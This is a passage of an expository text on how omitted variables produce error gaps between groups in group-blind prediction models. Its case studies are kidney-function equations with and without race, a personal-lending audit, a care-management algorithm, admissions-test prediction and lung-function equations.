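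Measuring GFR directly is slow. *Clinical factors associated with biased estimation of glomerular filtration rate* (Lahens, Vidal-Petiot and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements on 3,838 patients at a Paris hospital. Each measurement took four and a half hours after the injection of a radioactive tracer. Laboratories therefore usually estimate GFR from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys filter less. But according to *Importance of Creatinine Generation Rate in Estimating Glomerular Filtration Rate*, creatinine also depends on muscle mass, cooked meat in the diet, and the removal of creatinine by routes other than filtration. The standard equations include none of these factors, though they use age and sex as rough proxies for muscle mass.

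Older US equations also included race, because studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR. An equation without a race term in effect treats everyone of the same age and sex as producing the same amount of creatinine, so extra creatinine lowers the estimate even if the kidneys are filtering normally. A 2009 equation corrected for the average difference by multiplying the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients.

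Critics objected that race is a social category covering very different people, and that higher estimates could delay Black patients' treatment. Some hospitals stopped applying the multiplier. In 2021 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, the research group that had developed the 2009 equation, compared dropping the multiplier with using a new equation fitted without race.

For a 50-year-old man with 1.2 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation gives a GFR of 81 if he is Black and 70 if he is not. In both cases, deleting the race term gives 70 and the refitted equation gives 74.

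### Removing race with and without refitting

The Collaboration fitted its creatinine equations to data from 8,254 people, of whom 31.5% were Black, and tested the equations on a separate set of 4,050 people, of whom 14.3% were Black. Everyone in both sets had a measured GFR. The Collaboration also tested equations that use cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. The table shows the median error in the test data, with positive values meaning over-prediction. The gap is the figure for Black participants minus the figure for everyone else.

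| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race term | +3.7 | +0.5 | +3.2 (1.3 to 5.0) |
| Creatinine, race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | −7.6 (−9.0 to −6.1) |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | −7.6 (−9.5 to −5.6) |
| Cystatin C, which never had a race term | +0.1 | −0.7 | +0.8 (−0.8 to 2.5) |
| Both markers, with race term | +2.5 | +0.6 | +1.9 (0.6 to 3.2) |
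| Both markers, race term deleted | −3.4 | +0.6 | −4.0 (−5.3 to −2.6) |
| Both markers, refitted without race | −0.1 | +2.9 | −3.0 (−4.4 to −1.6) |

Deleting the race term from the creatinine equation left a gap in error of 7.6 between Black participants and everyone else, and refitting the equation without race left the same gap. The refitted equation's estimates were about 3.5 higher in both groups, which halved the error for Black participants but gave everyone else an error of similar size in the opposite direction. Without race as an input, each equation must give the same estimate to any two people with the same age, sex and creatinine. Raising all the estimates equally can shift error from one group to the other but cannot close the gap.

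The Collaboration confirmed this by refitting the equation with Black participants' weight varied between 0% and 100% of the fitting data. Each group's error changed, but the gap between the two errors did not. This follows from the derivation when the recorded inputs barely distinguish the groups, because the groups' shares of the data then affect only how much of the gap falls on each group.

The way the gap divided between the groups also fits the derivation. Refitting the equation without race moved the median error down by 7.3 for Black participants and up by 3.4 for the others, which are 68% and 32% of the total movement. By the group-share formula, the Black participants' share of the movement should equal the non-Black share of the fitting data, which was 68.5%. The match is this close partly by luck, because the formula applies to average errors in the fitting data and these are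 median errors in different people.

The two groups' errors do not cancel in the test data. If we treat the medians as averages, the overall error is $0.143 \times (-3.6) + 0.857 \times 3.9 = +2.8$. The smaller share of Black participants explains only part of this, because the overall error would still be +1.5 with the original mix. The equation with the race term was also slightly too high for both groups in the test data. When the Collaboration adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, that equation's errors shifted in both groups, but the gap between the groups stayed the same.

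Another reason not to expect exact cancellation is that the Collaboration fitted the equations to the logarithm of GFR. Even in the fitting data, the errors in the logarithm average zero, not the errors in millilitres.

Kidney researchers often judge an equation by the share of its estimates that fall within 30% of the measured value. For the creatinine equation with the race term, this share was 85.1% among Black participants and 89.5% among the others. Refitting the equation without race changed the shares to 87.2% and 86.5%. This brought the shares closer together, but the gap between the groups' median errors more than doubled in size and changed direction. The measure doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, and it ignores errors smaller than 30%, so it is poorly suited to finding a shift of a few units.

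Adding cystatin C to the equation with no race term reduced the gap from 7.6 to 3.0 and almost eliminated the error for Black participants. The equation with cystatin C alone had the smallest gap, but its estimates were less accurate for individuals. For Black participants, 84.6% of its estimates were within 30% of the measured value, compared with 90.5% for the equation with both markers.

These errors affect diagnoses. The Collaboration applied the equations to a US health survey and projected the results to all US adults. Switching from the creatinine equation with the race term to the refitted one would increase the number of Black adults counted as having chronic kidney disease by about 0.6 million and reduce the number of other adults by just over 3 million. A diagnosis can bring earlier treatment, but a low estimate of kidney function can also rule out drugs that are unsafe for people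 with weak kidneys.

*Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues based on 340 Black patients who had taken part in early drug trials. Deleting the race term from the 2009 equation increased the number of patients who would be ineligible for a drug or need an adjusted dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The 2021 equation should have a smaller effect because it lowers Black patients' estimates less than deletion does.

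The 2021 study's test data included only 579 Black participants, and none of its samples represented the general population. The participants had no serious additional illness, so the results may not apply to hospital patients. The study also compared Black participants with everyone else combined, so errors within the second group could cancel out.

### Later tests of the race-free equation

*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies with 44,721 patients. Six of the studies compared Black patients with others. Across the creatinine equations, the pooled error was −2.1 for Black patients and −1.3 for others, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures don't necessarily contradict the gap of 7.6, because they combine equations with and without a race term, which erred in opposite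 directions for Black patients in the Collaboration's data. Pooling different equations can therefore hide errors in the same way as pooling different groups. The individual results for Black patients ranged from +9.0 to −12.3.

Yan and colleagues argue that the general inaccuracy of creatinine equations matters at least as much as whether they include a race term. This is a reasonable warning for a doctor treating one patient, since an estimate can easily be wrong by much more than 7.6. The gap still matters for groups, because an error shared by a whole group shifts all its members' estimates in the same direction, while random errors put patients on the wrong side of a diagnostic threshold in both directions.

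In the Paris data, Lahens and colleagues found that the race-free 2021 creatinine equation gave a ratio of estimated to measured GFR that was 13.6% lower for patients who reported sub-Saharan African origin than for other patients. The 2009 equation with its race term produced no gap. Adjusting for age, sex, body mass index and several illnesses and drugs reduced the 2021 equation's gap only to 11.8%, so differences in these recorded factors explain little of it.

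The 2021 equation overestimated GFR for the Paris patients overall, by a median of 12%. A rough calculation from this median and the gap between the groups suggests that the equation was about right for patients of African origin and about 15% too high for the rest. Many of the patients had kidney transplants or other conditions that affect creatinine, and the method of measuring GFR differed from the one used to develop the equation. Either factor could shift the errors for both groups without changing the gap between them.

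The Paris results are also less favourable to cystatin C. The Collaboration's equation using cystatin C alone gave a ratio 3% higher for patients of African origin (7% after adjustment). The 2021 equation using both markers gave a ratio 5.4% lower (1.9% after adjustment). Part of the benefit of combining the markers therefore seems to come from two errors that offset each other, which may not happen in every population.

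Researchers have not fully explained why creatinine differs between the groups. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, by Hsu, Yang and colleagues, took account of several influences on creatinine besides GFR, but the errors from leaving out race persisted, according to Yan and colleagues. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* links some of the variation in creatinine to genetic variants. The equation's omitted-variable error can therefore be measured even though nobody can yet name all the variables.

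An equation can have an overall mean error near zero and still be less accurate for one group than another. In *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study from England, Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026) tested the equations on 1,167 adults with moderate kidney disease. The 2021 creatinine equation had a mean error of 0.0 (interval −0.6 to +0.5), but a smaller share of its estimates fell within 30% of the measured value for Black participants than for white participants. The comparison included only 60 Black participants and does not show whether their estimates were too high or too low.

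Lamb and colleagues also found that creatinine equations tended to overestimate GFR in people whose measured GFR was low and underestimate it in people whose measured GFR was high. This is weaker evidence of a fault than it appears, because sorting people by measured GFR, as they did, tends to produce this pattern even when an equation is well calibrated.

The clearest case of opposite errors under the 2021 equation comes from a London study of 188 people with diabetes and kidney disease (Paterson, Vito and colleagues, 2026, *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease*). The equation's estimates were 7.6 too low for Black participants (95% interval 2.3 to 13.1) and 7.5 too high for South Asian participants (4.8 to 10.1). The figure for Black participants is very uncertain because there were only about 17 of them. The South Asian figure is based on about 87 people, a group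 that the Collaboration's two categories would have merged with white participants. Overestimating South Asian patients' kidney function risks starting their treatment too late.

*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, a larger European study, compared estimates for 21,617 people in Amsterdam. Moving from the 2009 equation to the 2021 equation lowered the estimates for Ghanaian and African Surinamese participants and slightly raised them for others. The study had no measured GFR, so it could not test which group's estimates became more accurate.

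### Testing a lender through its profits

Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. Software approved and priced the loans without human involvement. US law bars lenders from using race or gender in these decisions, so the platform's model was group-blind. The researchers had all of the model's inputs and the borrowers' monthly repayments, but the lender withheld the model's predicted risks, so they could not calculate the model's prediction errors directly.

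They started with a test proposed by the economist Gary Becker, which compares the lender's profits across groups. A lender that predicts risk correctly can charge riskier borrowers enough extra interest to make up for their defaults, so it should earn about the same return from each group. If it earns less from one group, it has probably charged that group too little for its risk.

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans and wants a return of 8%. It predicts that 10% of borrowers will default and repay nothing, so it charges everyone 20% interest, because $0.90 \times 1.20 = 1.08$. In fact, a third of the borrowers belong to a group with a default rate of 12%, and the rest have a default rate of 9%. The lender earns 5.6% on loans to the first group and 9.2% on loans to the second. Its overall return is exactly 8%, so its accounts show no sign of a problem.

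Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the repayments are equal in value to the amount lent. This return was 7.7% for loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% for loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3% for men and 9.1% for women, and loans to men also earned less than loans to women within each racial group.

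Black borrowers still paid a higher average interest rate than white borrowers, at 20.2% compared with 19.4%. But they also defaulted more often, at 13.4% compared with 10.7%, and the higher interest rate did not fully cover the added risk.

Comparing profits avoids the infra-marginality problem that affects default rates, but a profit gap can have causes other than prediction errors. For example, a cautious lender may want a higher return from riskier borrowers. This lender did, and its average target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. Its caution should have made loans to these groups slightly more profitable, but they were less profitable.

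Another possibility is that Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only cheap offers. To test this, Coots and colleagues used a second dataset of 125,345 loan applications from 2021 to 2023. They predicted what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. Predicted profits were still lower for Black applicants and men. This check is indirect, because the predictions came from people who had accepted their loans, and those who turned theirs down may have been different.

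A lender might also charge some people more because they are less likely to look elsewhere. The profit test can't distinguish this kind of pricing from errors in predicted risk. Coots and colleagues regard this as an advantage in a legal audit, since US courts have not accepted such pricing as a justification for group differences. But it also means that a profit gap alone is not enough evidence of an omitted variable.

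### Rebuilding the risk model

The researchers therefore built their own group-blind model from the lender's inputs. They used boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, and scored each loan with a model trained on other loans. Their model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It slightly overestimated the risk for women and was well calibrated for men.

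These errors can cancel because Black borrowers made up only 10.4% of the sample, so a small error among everyone else is enough to balance a large one among them. For instance, if the model's predictions were 2 percentage points too low for Black borrowers, predictions only 0.23 points too high for everyone else would bring the overall mean error to zero. An error that small would be hard to see on a calibration plot.

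If the model is right on average, its errors for women must also be offset by opposite errors for other borrowers. The offset may come from the 17% of borrowers whose gender the lender could not infer. These borrowers defaulted at a rate of 12.3%, compared with 11.8% for men and 10.5% for women.

A second model also received the inferred race and gender of each borrower, and its predictions matched the default rates in all the groups. Yet its ranking score (AUC) was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the group-blind model, a difference well within the margin of error. Comparing the models by AUC alone would therefore not have revealed the group-blind model's group errors.

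The rebuilt model might differ from the lender's real one, so Coots and colleagues also looked at the interest rates the lender charged. Those rates should rise with the lender's own predicted risks. If the predictions were equally accurate for each group, borrowers who paid the same interest rate should have had similar default rates. Instead, among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted slightly less often than men. This is good evidence that the lender's own predictions had errors in the same directions, although other influences on its prices could produce part of the pattern.

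The researchers estimated that using the group-aware model would raise the average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and by 0.3 points for men. The average loan to a Black borrower was about $8,700 over three years, so the increase would add roughly $130 in interest. Approval rates would fall by about 3 points for Black borrowers and rise by about 1.5 points for women. The law would not allow the lender to use this model, so these figures are estimates of how much the errors affected interest rates and approvals.

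### What the loan data cannot settle

The platform inferred race and gender from borrowers' names and other details, but could not infer race for 14.6% of borrowers. Coots and colleagues got similar results whether they weighted borrowers by their probability of belonging to each group or assigned each borrower to the most likely group. They suggest that labelling errors may have made the gaps look smaller than they are. If both mislabelling and defaults vary by neighbourhood, the errors could instead have made the gaps look larger, as Xin and colleagues found for Black voters' car-insurance premiums.

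The inferred labels also limit what we can conclude from the group-aware model. The model received each borrower's probability of belonging to each race, and the researchers used the same probabilities to check its calibration, so a flexible model should pass almost automatically. The result shows that the inferred labels contain information about default that the other inputs lack, but some of that information may be about neighbourhoods rather than race.

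The data include repayment only for people who got a loan, so the error gap among all applicants could be larger or smaller than the gap among borrowers. The audit also cannot test whether the lender rejected people fairly. A lender could reject some applicants from one group at random, offer the rest fair prices, and still pass the profit test.

Most repayments on these loans fell due during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the pandemic affected the groups' finances differently, some of the gap may come from events that no input available in 2019 could have predicted. Repeating the audit with loans from another period would help separate a lasting omission from a temporary shock. A purely temporary cause is less likely, though, because Coots and colleagues cite other studies in which credit scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women.

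They cannot say which variable is missing. One possibility they mention is help from family and friends, which could let one borrower keep up payments after losing a job while another with the same income and credit history defaults. But they had no data on this and describe it as one of many possible explanations.

### The same direction of error, with different consequences

The kidney evidence is stronger than the loan evidence in most respects. Researchers measured the outcome for everyone in the test data, participants mostly reported their own race, and the equations are public. A second blood marker, cystatin C, also let the researchers reduce the gap without using race. The lending researchers had far more people to study, but they had to infer both each person's group and the lender's predictions, and they had no equivalent of cystatin C.

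The errors for Black people were in the same direction in both American audits, but the effects differed. Black borrowers paid less interest than their default risk justified, and women paid more. The lower interest benefited most of the Black borrowers, although someone who takes a loan because it looks affordable and then defaults may be worse off than without it. The effect on Black patients is harder to classify, because an estimate of kidney function that is too low may get a patient treated earlier but later keep them out of a drug trial.

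## Finding the cause and the missing variable

The lending researchers found an error gap but could not say which variable was missing, or be sure that a missing variable explained the whole gap. At least six causes can produce the same gap. An auditor who assumes the wrong cause may pay for new data that cannot help, or adjust predictions that were already right.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
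|---|---|---|
| Outcome recorded differently by group | Measure the outcome in a second way | The gap changes although the inputs stay the same |
| Sample selected differently by group | Get outcomes for some people the organisation would normally leave out | The gap differs between the selected people and everyone |
| Wrong shape of model | Fit a more flexible model to the same inputs | The gap closes on new data |
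| Too little data for a group | Refit the model on larger and larger samples | The gap shrinks as the sample grows |
| Noisy input | Measure the input again and average the readings | The gap shrinks by about as much as the noise formula predicts |
| Omitted variable | Collect the suspected variable and add it | The gap shrinks, and so does the group difference among people with the same inputs |

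Several causes can operate at once. It makes sense to check the outcome and the sample first, because the other four checks use them to measure the gap.

### Check the outcome first

The care-management algorithm mentioned earlier is the best-known case of a misleading outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year.

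An audit that checked the scores against cost would have found nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically enrolled patients in its extra-care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

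The scores understated Black patients' illness because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this difference, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and lower trust in the health system.

The researchers then trained three new models without race, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% of patients when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. A missing input cannot explain these differences, because all three models used the same inputs.

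The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost from the same inputs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The remaining 16% could have any of the other causes. The 2026 reanalysis also found a small gap in a model trained to predict illness.

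*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a check based on how well a model can learn from each group's data. In the care-management data, high-risk Black and white patients differed on this measure when the outcome was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. The check can show that the choice of outcome matters, but someone who knows the programme's purpose still has to decide which outcome is right.

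Adding variables can make predictions worse if the model is trained to predict the wrong outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts arrests because nobody can observe all crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences to get the same record, so they may be less likely to offend again, but they are more likely to be arrested. Adding neighbourhood to the model then improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

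Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same problem in the synthetic care-management records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 128 inputs describing current health and one with 150, which added past costs and demographic details. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year. An auditor who looks for missing variables before checking whether the model predicts the right outcome could therefore add one that makes the model worse at identifying these patients.

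### People missing from the data

Like lenders, police and employers learn outcomes only for the people they choose. Police, for example, find out whether someone is carrying contraband only if they search that person. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) study what happens when that choice depends on information that nobody records.

Suppose police stop 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, all with the same recorded details. In each group, half behave suspiciously and have a 50% chance of carrying contraband, while the rest have a 10% chance, so the true carrying rate is 30% in both groups. Officers notice the behaviour but do not record it. They search only the suspicious half of group A, but they are biased against group B and search everyone in it.

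The officers find contraband on 250 of the 500 people they search in group A and on 300 of the 1,000 in group B. A group-blind model trained on these searches predicts 36.7% for everyone. Among the people searched, this prediction is 13.3 percentage points too low for group A and 6.7 points too high for group B. Among everyone stopped, it is 6.7 points too high for both groups. An audit of the searches would therefore show a 20-point gap between the groups' errors, but there is no gap among everyone stopped, the people the police would use the model on.

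A group-aware model, by contrast, predicts 50% for group A and 30% for group B. This matches the search results exactly, so the model would pass an audit of the searches, but among everyone stopped it over-predicts by 20 points for group A. Rambachan and Roth prove a general version of this result, which they call bias reversal. The more biased officers are against a group, the lower the model's predictions for that group, because indiscriminate searches include more people carrying nothing. The proof assumes an accurate record of what each search found. If the model instead predicts whom officers will search, it reproduces their bias.

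A warning sign is that the organisation selects people with the same recorded details at different rates in the two groups, as in this example (50% and 100%). To measure the effect, the auditor needs outcomes for some of the people who are normally missing from the data. For instance, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

### Model shape, sample size and noise

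If the model has the wrong functional form, a more flexible model with the same inputs should remove the gap in errors between groups. A partial reduction is harder to interpret, because a flexible model can also infer group membership better from those inputs, as in the proxy version of the two-group example.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a more systematic way to separate the causes. They divide a group's average squared error into three parts:

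- *Noise* is the variation in outcomes that no model could predict from the inputs and group membership.
- *Variance* is the error that arises because a model's predictions change from one training sample to another.
- *Bias* is the error that remains when the model's average prediction over many training samples differs from the best possible prediction.

The remedies they suggest are more informative inputs for noise, more training data for variance, and a better-suited model for bias.

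Chen and colleagues test for variance by retraining a model on samples of different sizes and plotting how the groups' errors change. In one experiment, a model predicted whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the difference between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. But when they extrapolated the curves to unlimited data, differences of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates remained. In another experiment, where a model predicted ratings from book reviews, they estimated that more data on the less represented gender of author might eliminate the difference in squared error.

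To find where new inputs would help, Chen and colleagues look for kinds of people for whom error rates differ most between groups. In the income data, the model missed 41% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs but only 16% of high-earning men in the same jobs. In all other jobs, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. The recorded inputs may explain managers' pay better for men, so the researchers suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories.

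Squared errors have no sign, so this method needs care when used to study an error gap. Chen and colleagues also define the best possible prediction as one that uses group membership, although they trained their models without it. By their definition, the mean errors of −3.2 and +0.8 in the two-group example count as bias, adding 10.24 to group A's squared error and 0.64 to group B's. Yet a more flexible group-blind model would not reduce these mean errors, because the cause is a missing variable. An auditor should therefore not rule out a missing variable just because most of the difference appears under "bias".

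The sign of a group's mean error also helps show whether a small sample or an omitted variable caused it. Suppose a group-aware model learns group A's average from 25 people, and errors have a standard deviation of 12, as in the earlier audit. Its mean error for the group will typically be about 2.4, in either direction. If the auditor retrains the model on new samples, the direction will keep changing, whereas an omitted variable pushes the error the same way each time. Some models pull predictions for small groups towards the majority's average, which also pushes the error in a consistent direction, but this error shrinks as the group's data increase.

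The mix of groups should stay the same in these tests. Changing the mix can shift error from one group to the other without closing the gap, as the kidney researchers found when they varied the weight of Black participants. An improvement for the smaller group might then look like evidence that it had too little data.

The best test for a noisy input is a second measurement. When the two-group example used a noisy record of $X_2$, the gap was −2. Averaging two independent readings halves the noise variance, so refitting the model with the average should shrink the gap to about −1.3. If the gap stays the same, noise in that input is not the cause.

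### Adding candidates one at a time

When the other causes do not explain the gap, the auditor can collect candidate variables, add each one to the model, and track two numbers. The first is the error gap of the group-blind model. The second is the *group coefficient*, which estimates how much the groups' outcomes differ among people with the same inputs. It comes from a second regression that also includes group membership, coded as 1 for group A and 0 for group B. In the two-group example, the group coefficient is 4.

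If both regressions are linear and fitted to the same data, the two numbers are linked:

$$\text{error gap} = -(1 - R^2) \times \text{group coefficient},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in group membership that a linear regression on the inputs can explain. A new variable can therefore shrink the error gap in two ways. It may explain why the outcomes differ, which lowers the group coefficient, or it may just reveal who belongs to which group, which raises $R^2$.

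The table shows the effect of adding different variables in the two-group example. The noisy measurement is the one described above, assuming $X_2$ has a variance of 0.64 within each group. The group marker averages 2 higher in group A, also has a variance of 0.64 within each group, and has no effect on the outcome.

| Variable added | Error gap | Group coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 4 |
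| The missing variable, $X_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| A noisy measurement of $X_2$ | −2 | 2.2 |
| A group marker | −2 | 4 |

The group coefficient distinguishes the last two variables, which look equally informative from the error gap alone. It can do so because the marker does not explain why the outcomes differ.

Adding any variable related to $X_2$ among members of the same group will lower the group coefficient, so a fall does not prove that the analyst has found the cause. In the school example, library loans could stand in for tutoring. A stand-in may stop working in a population where its link to the real cause is different, so the analyst should repeat the test on data from elsewhere. A variable that matters can also widen the gap, because when two missing variables have opposite effects, adding one exposes the effect of the other.

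Analysts often report the share of a group difference that each variable explains, but the share depends on the order in which they add the variables. Suppose education alone would lower the group coefficient from 4 to 2, income alone would do the same, and the two together would lower it to 1.5. Whichever variable comes first explains 50% of the difference, and the other explains 12.5%. Reporting both figures for each variable avoids attributing all of their overlap to the one added first.

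### Selection tests

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in tests used for college admission and hiring. To check for bias in Cleary's sense, researchers usually fit

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1X + \beta_2G + \beta_3XG,$$

where $Y$ is a later result such as college grades, $X$ is the test score and $G$ is group membership. If $\beta_2$ is not zero, the groups' lines have different intercepts. If $\beta_3$ is not zero, they have different slopes, so the size of the error depends on the score.

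Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016), in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, report that studies usually find that, on average, tests over-predict grades slightly for Black and Hispanic students and under-predict them for women. The SAT figures for men and women given earlier fit this pattern. In data from 176 colleges, Aguinis and colleagues also found that these differences varied between colleges by more than chance and other statistical artefacts could explain.

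A difference in intercepts may come from a variable the analyst left out rather than from the test. Sackett and colleagues showed this with US Army data. They looked for racial differences in 79 pairings of a personality measure with a later outcome. When they analysed one measure at a time, the intercepts differed in 45 pairings and the slopes in 7. Adding a general ability score from the Army's aptitude tests changed the conclusion about the intercept in 32 pairings and about the slope in 3.

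The two-group example has the same structure if $X_1$ is a personality score and $X_2$ is ability. Both groups have the same average personality score, and the score predicts equally well in each. An analyst who leaves out ability will still find a difference of 4 in the intercepts and may conclude that the personality test is biased. That conclusion is wrong if the employer also uses an ability test. An employer that uses only the personality test will make predictions that are too low for group A, but a better personality test would not fix this.

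In *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021), Dahlke and Sackett therefore recommend testing the combination of scores that a college or employer uses to make decisions. They also found that the familiar differences by race and ethnicity recur across samples. The College Board funded their research, and Sackett has worked for it as a consultant.

Aguinis and Culpepper dispute the view that these differences are small and always favour minority groups. In College Board data, they found that a model with different intercepts and slopes for the two groups fitted best in all 247 Black–white comparisons and all 264 Latinx–white ones. Such a uniform result is surprising because a comparison could include as few as 15 students from one group, so a simpler model should sometimes have fitted best by chance.

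Their algebra is more useful for finding causes. When a test works the same way in both groups and nothing relevant is missing, feature noise alone makes the intercepts differ by

$$\beta_1(1 - r)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\beta_1$ is the effect of true ability, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the groups' average abilities, and $r$ is the test's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If $\beta_1$ is 0.5, the reliability is 0.8 and one group averages 0.8 lower, that group's intercept will be 0.08 lower, so the common line will over-predict for it. Test publishers usually report reliability, so an analyst can estimate this part and see how much of the difference is left for other causes to explain. Aguinis and Culpepper suggest opportunity to learn, academic advising and the difficulty of students' courses as possible omitted variables, but the data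 they analysed do not include them.

Over-predicting a group's grades does not show that the test overstates that group's ability, either. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, point out that predicting test scores from grades, instead of grades from scores, can make the test seem biased in the opposite direction. Suppose test scores and college grades each equal ability plus random noise, in the same way for everyone. Noise makes up a fifth of the variance in scores and half of the variance in grades within each group, and one group's average ability is 0.8 standard deviations lower than the other's.

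Members of this group will have grades 0.16 lower than other students with the same test score, so the test seems to favour them. But their test scores will be 0.4 lower than those of other students with the same grades, so the test also seems to penalise them. Both differences come from noise alone. A college forecasting grades from scores needs the first comparison, but it should not treat the result as evidence of how well the test measures ability in each group.

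Selective hiring can also make it hard to tell whether a test over-predicts or under-predicts a group's performance. Aguinis and Culpepper describe a dispute about this for ability tests and Hispanic workers. Berry and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the tests often under-predict these workers' performance. In 2023, Sackett, Zhang and Berry concluded from other data that the tests over-predict it, though they said this depended on the statistical corrections. The dispute was mainly about whether to adjust for the narrower range of test scores among people who were hired. When the direction of an error depends on such an adjustment, it is too early to look for an omitted variable.

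### Lung function

Doctors test lungs by asking a patient to breathe out as hard as possible into a device that measures the volume of air. They compare this volume with the one an equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also included race, because healthy Black adults have smaller lung volumes on average than healthy white adults of the same age, sex and height. An equation without race therefore tends to predict too large a volume for Black patients, which can make healthy lungs look impaired.

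*Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (Shah, Diao and colleagues, 2025) looked for measurements that could explain the difference. It used data on 156,526 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 3,367 from NHANES, a US health survey. All were aged 40 to 80, had never smoked and had no known lung disease. The researchers added variables one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved predictions, and recorded how much the race coefficient shrank.

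They also built equations from UK Biobank data, with and without race, and tested them on both populations. The table shows their main results for Black participants.

| | NHANES | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from white participants after adjusting for age and sex | −687 ml | −871 ml |
| Share explained by standing height | 5% | 17% |
| Further share explained by sitting height | 26% | 8% |
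| Reduction in average error from adding race to an equation with age, sex and height | 29.5% | 47.4% |
| The same, with sitting height also in the equation | 20.5% | 42.6% |
| The same, with sitting height and waist circumference | 0.9% | 40.3% |

Sitting height is a plausible missing variable because it reflects the length of the trunk, which contains the lungs. In both populations, Black participants had shorter trunks relative to their height than white participants did.

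The contrast between 26% and 8% arises partly because standing height was entered first. In NHANES, Black and white participants had almost the same average standing height, so it could explain little, and sitting height accounted for most of what the two measurements explained. In UK Biobank, Black participants were shorter on average, so standing height explained more. The combined shares were much closer, at 31% of the difference in NHANES and 25% in UK Biobank, leaving most of the difference unexplained in both.

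The order in which variables were added also affected how much social variables, such as income and education, explained. They explained 6% to 8% of the racial differences in UK Biobank and 10% to 38% in NHANES before body measurements were added, but almost nothing afterward. Shah and colleagues note that body measurements may already reflect conditions during childhood, when the lungs and body are growing. A small share for income in the full analysis is therefore weak evidence that poverty has no effect.

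The 0.9% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that three body measurements can replace race, because it partly reflects a loss of accuracy in the equation with race. In NHANES, adding waist circumference reduced the average error of the equation without race from 0.55 to 0.47 litres for Black participants. The published percentages imply that the error of the equation with race rose at the same time, from about 0.44 to 0.47 litres. These are averages of the errors' sizes, so they do not show whether the predictions were too high or too low.

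In UK Biobank, the equation with race had an average error of about 0.39 litres for Black participants, whichever body measurements it included. If sitting height and waist circumference explained much of the variation among Black participants, adding them should have reduced this error. These measurements may therefore have improved the equation without race largely by indicating who was Black.

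The results for immigration status show the risk of using group markers more clearly. In UK Biobank, 70% of Black participants and 89% of Asian participants were immigrants, compared with 4% of white participants. Adding immigration status to the equation reduced the average error for Black participants from 0.65 to 0.51 litres. In NHANES, where only 15% of Black participants were immigrants, it did not reduce the error for Black participants. For Hispanic participants, 62% of whom were immigrants, it raised the error from 0.38 to 0.55 litres. The equation apparently reflected a link between immigration and smaller lungs in the British data that did not hold for Hispanic Americans.

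The 2007–2008 NHANES records did not include sitting height, so the researchers estimated it with a model that used race as an input. The estimates therefore contain some information about race, which may have increased the share of the racial difference that sitting height appeared to explain.

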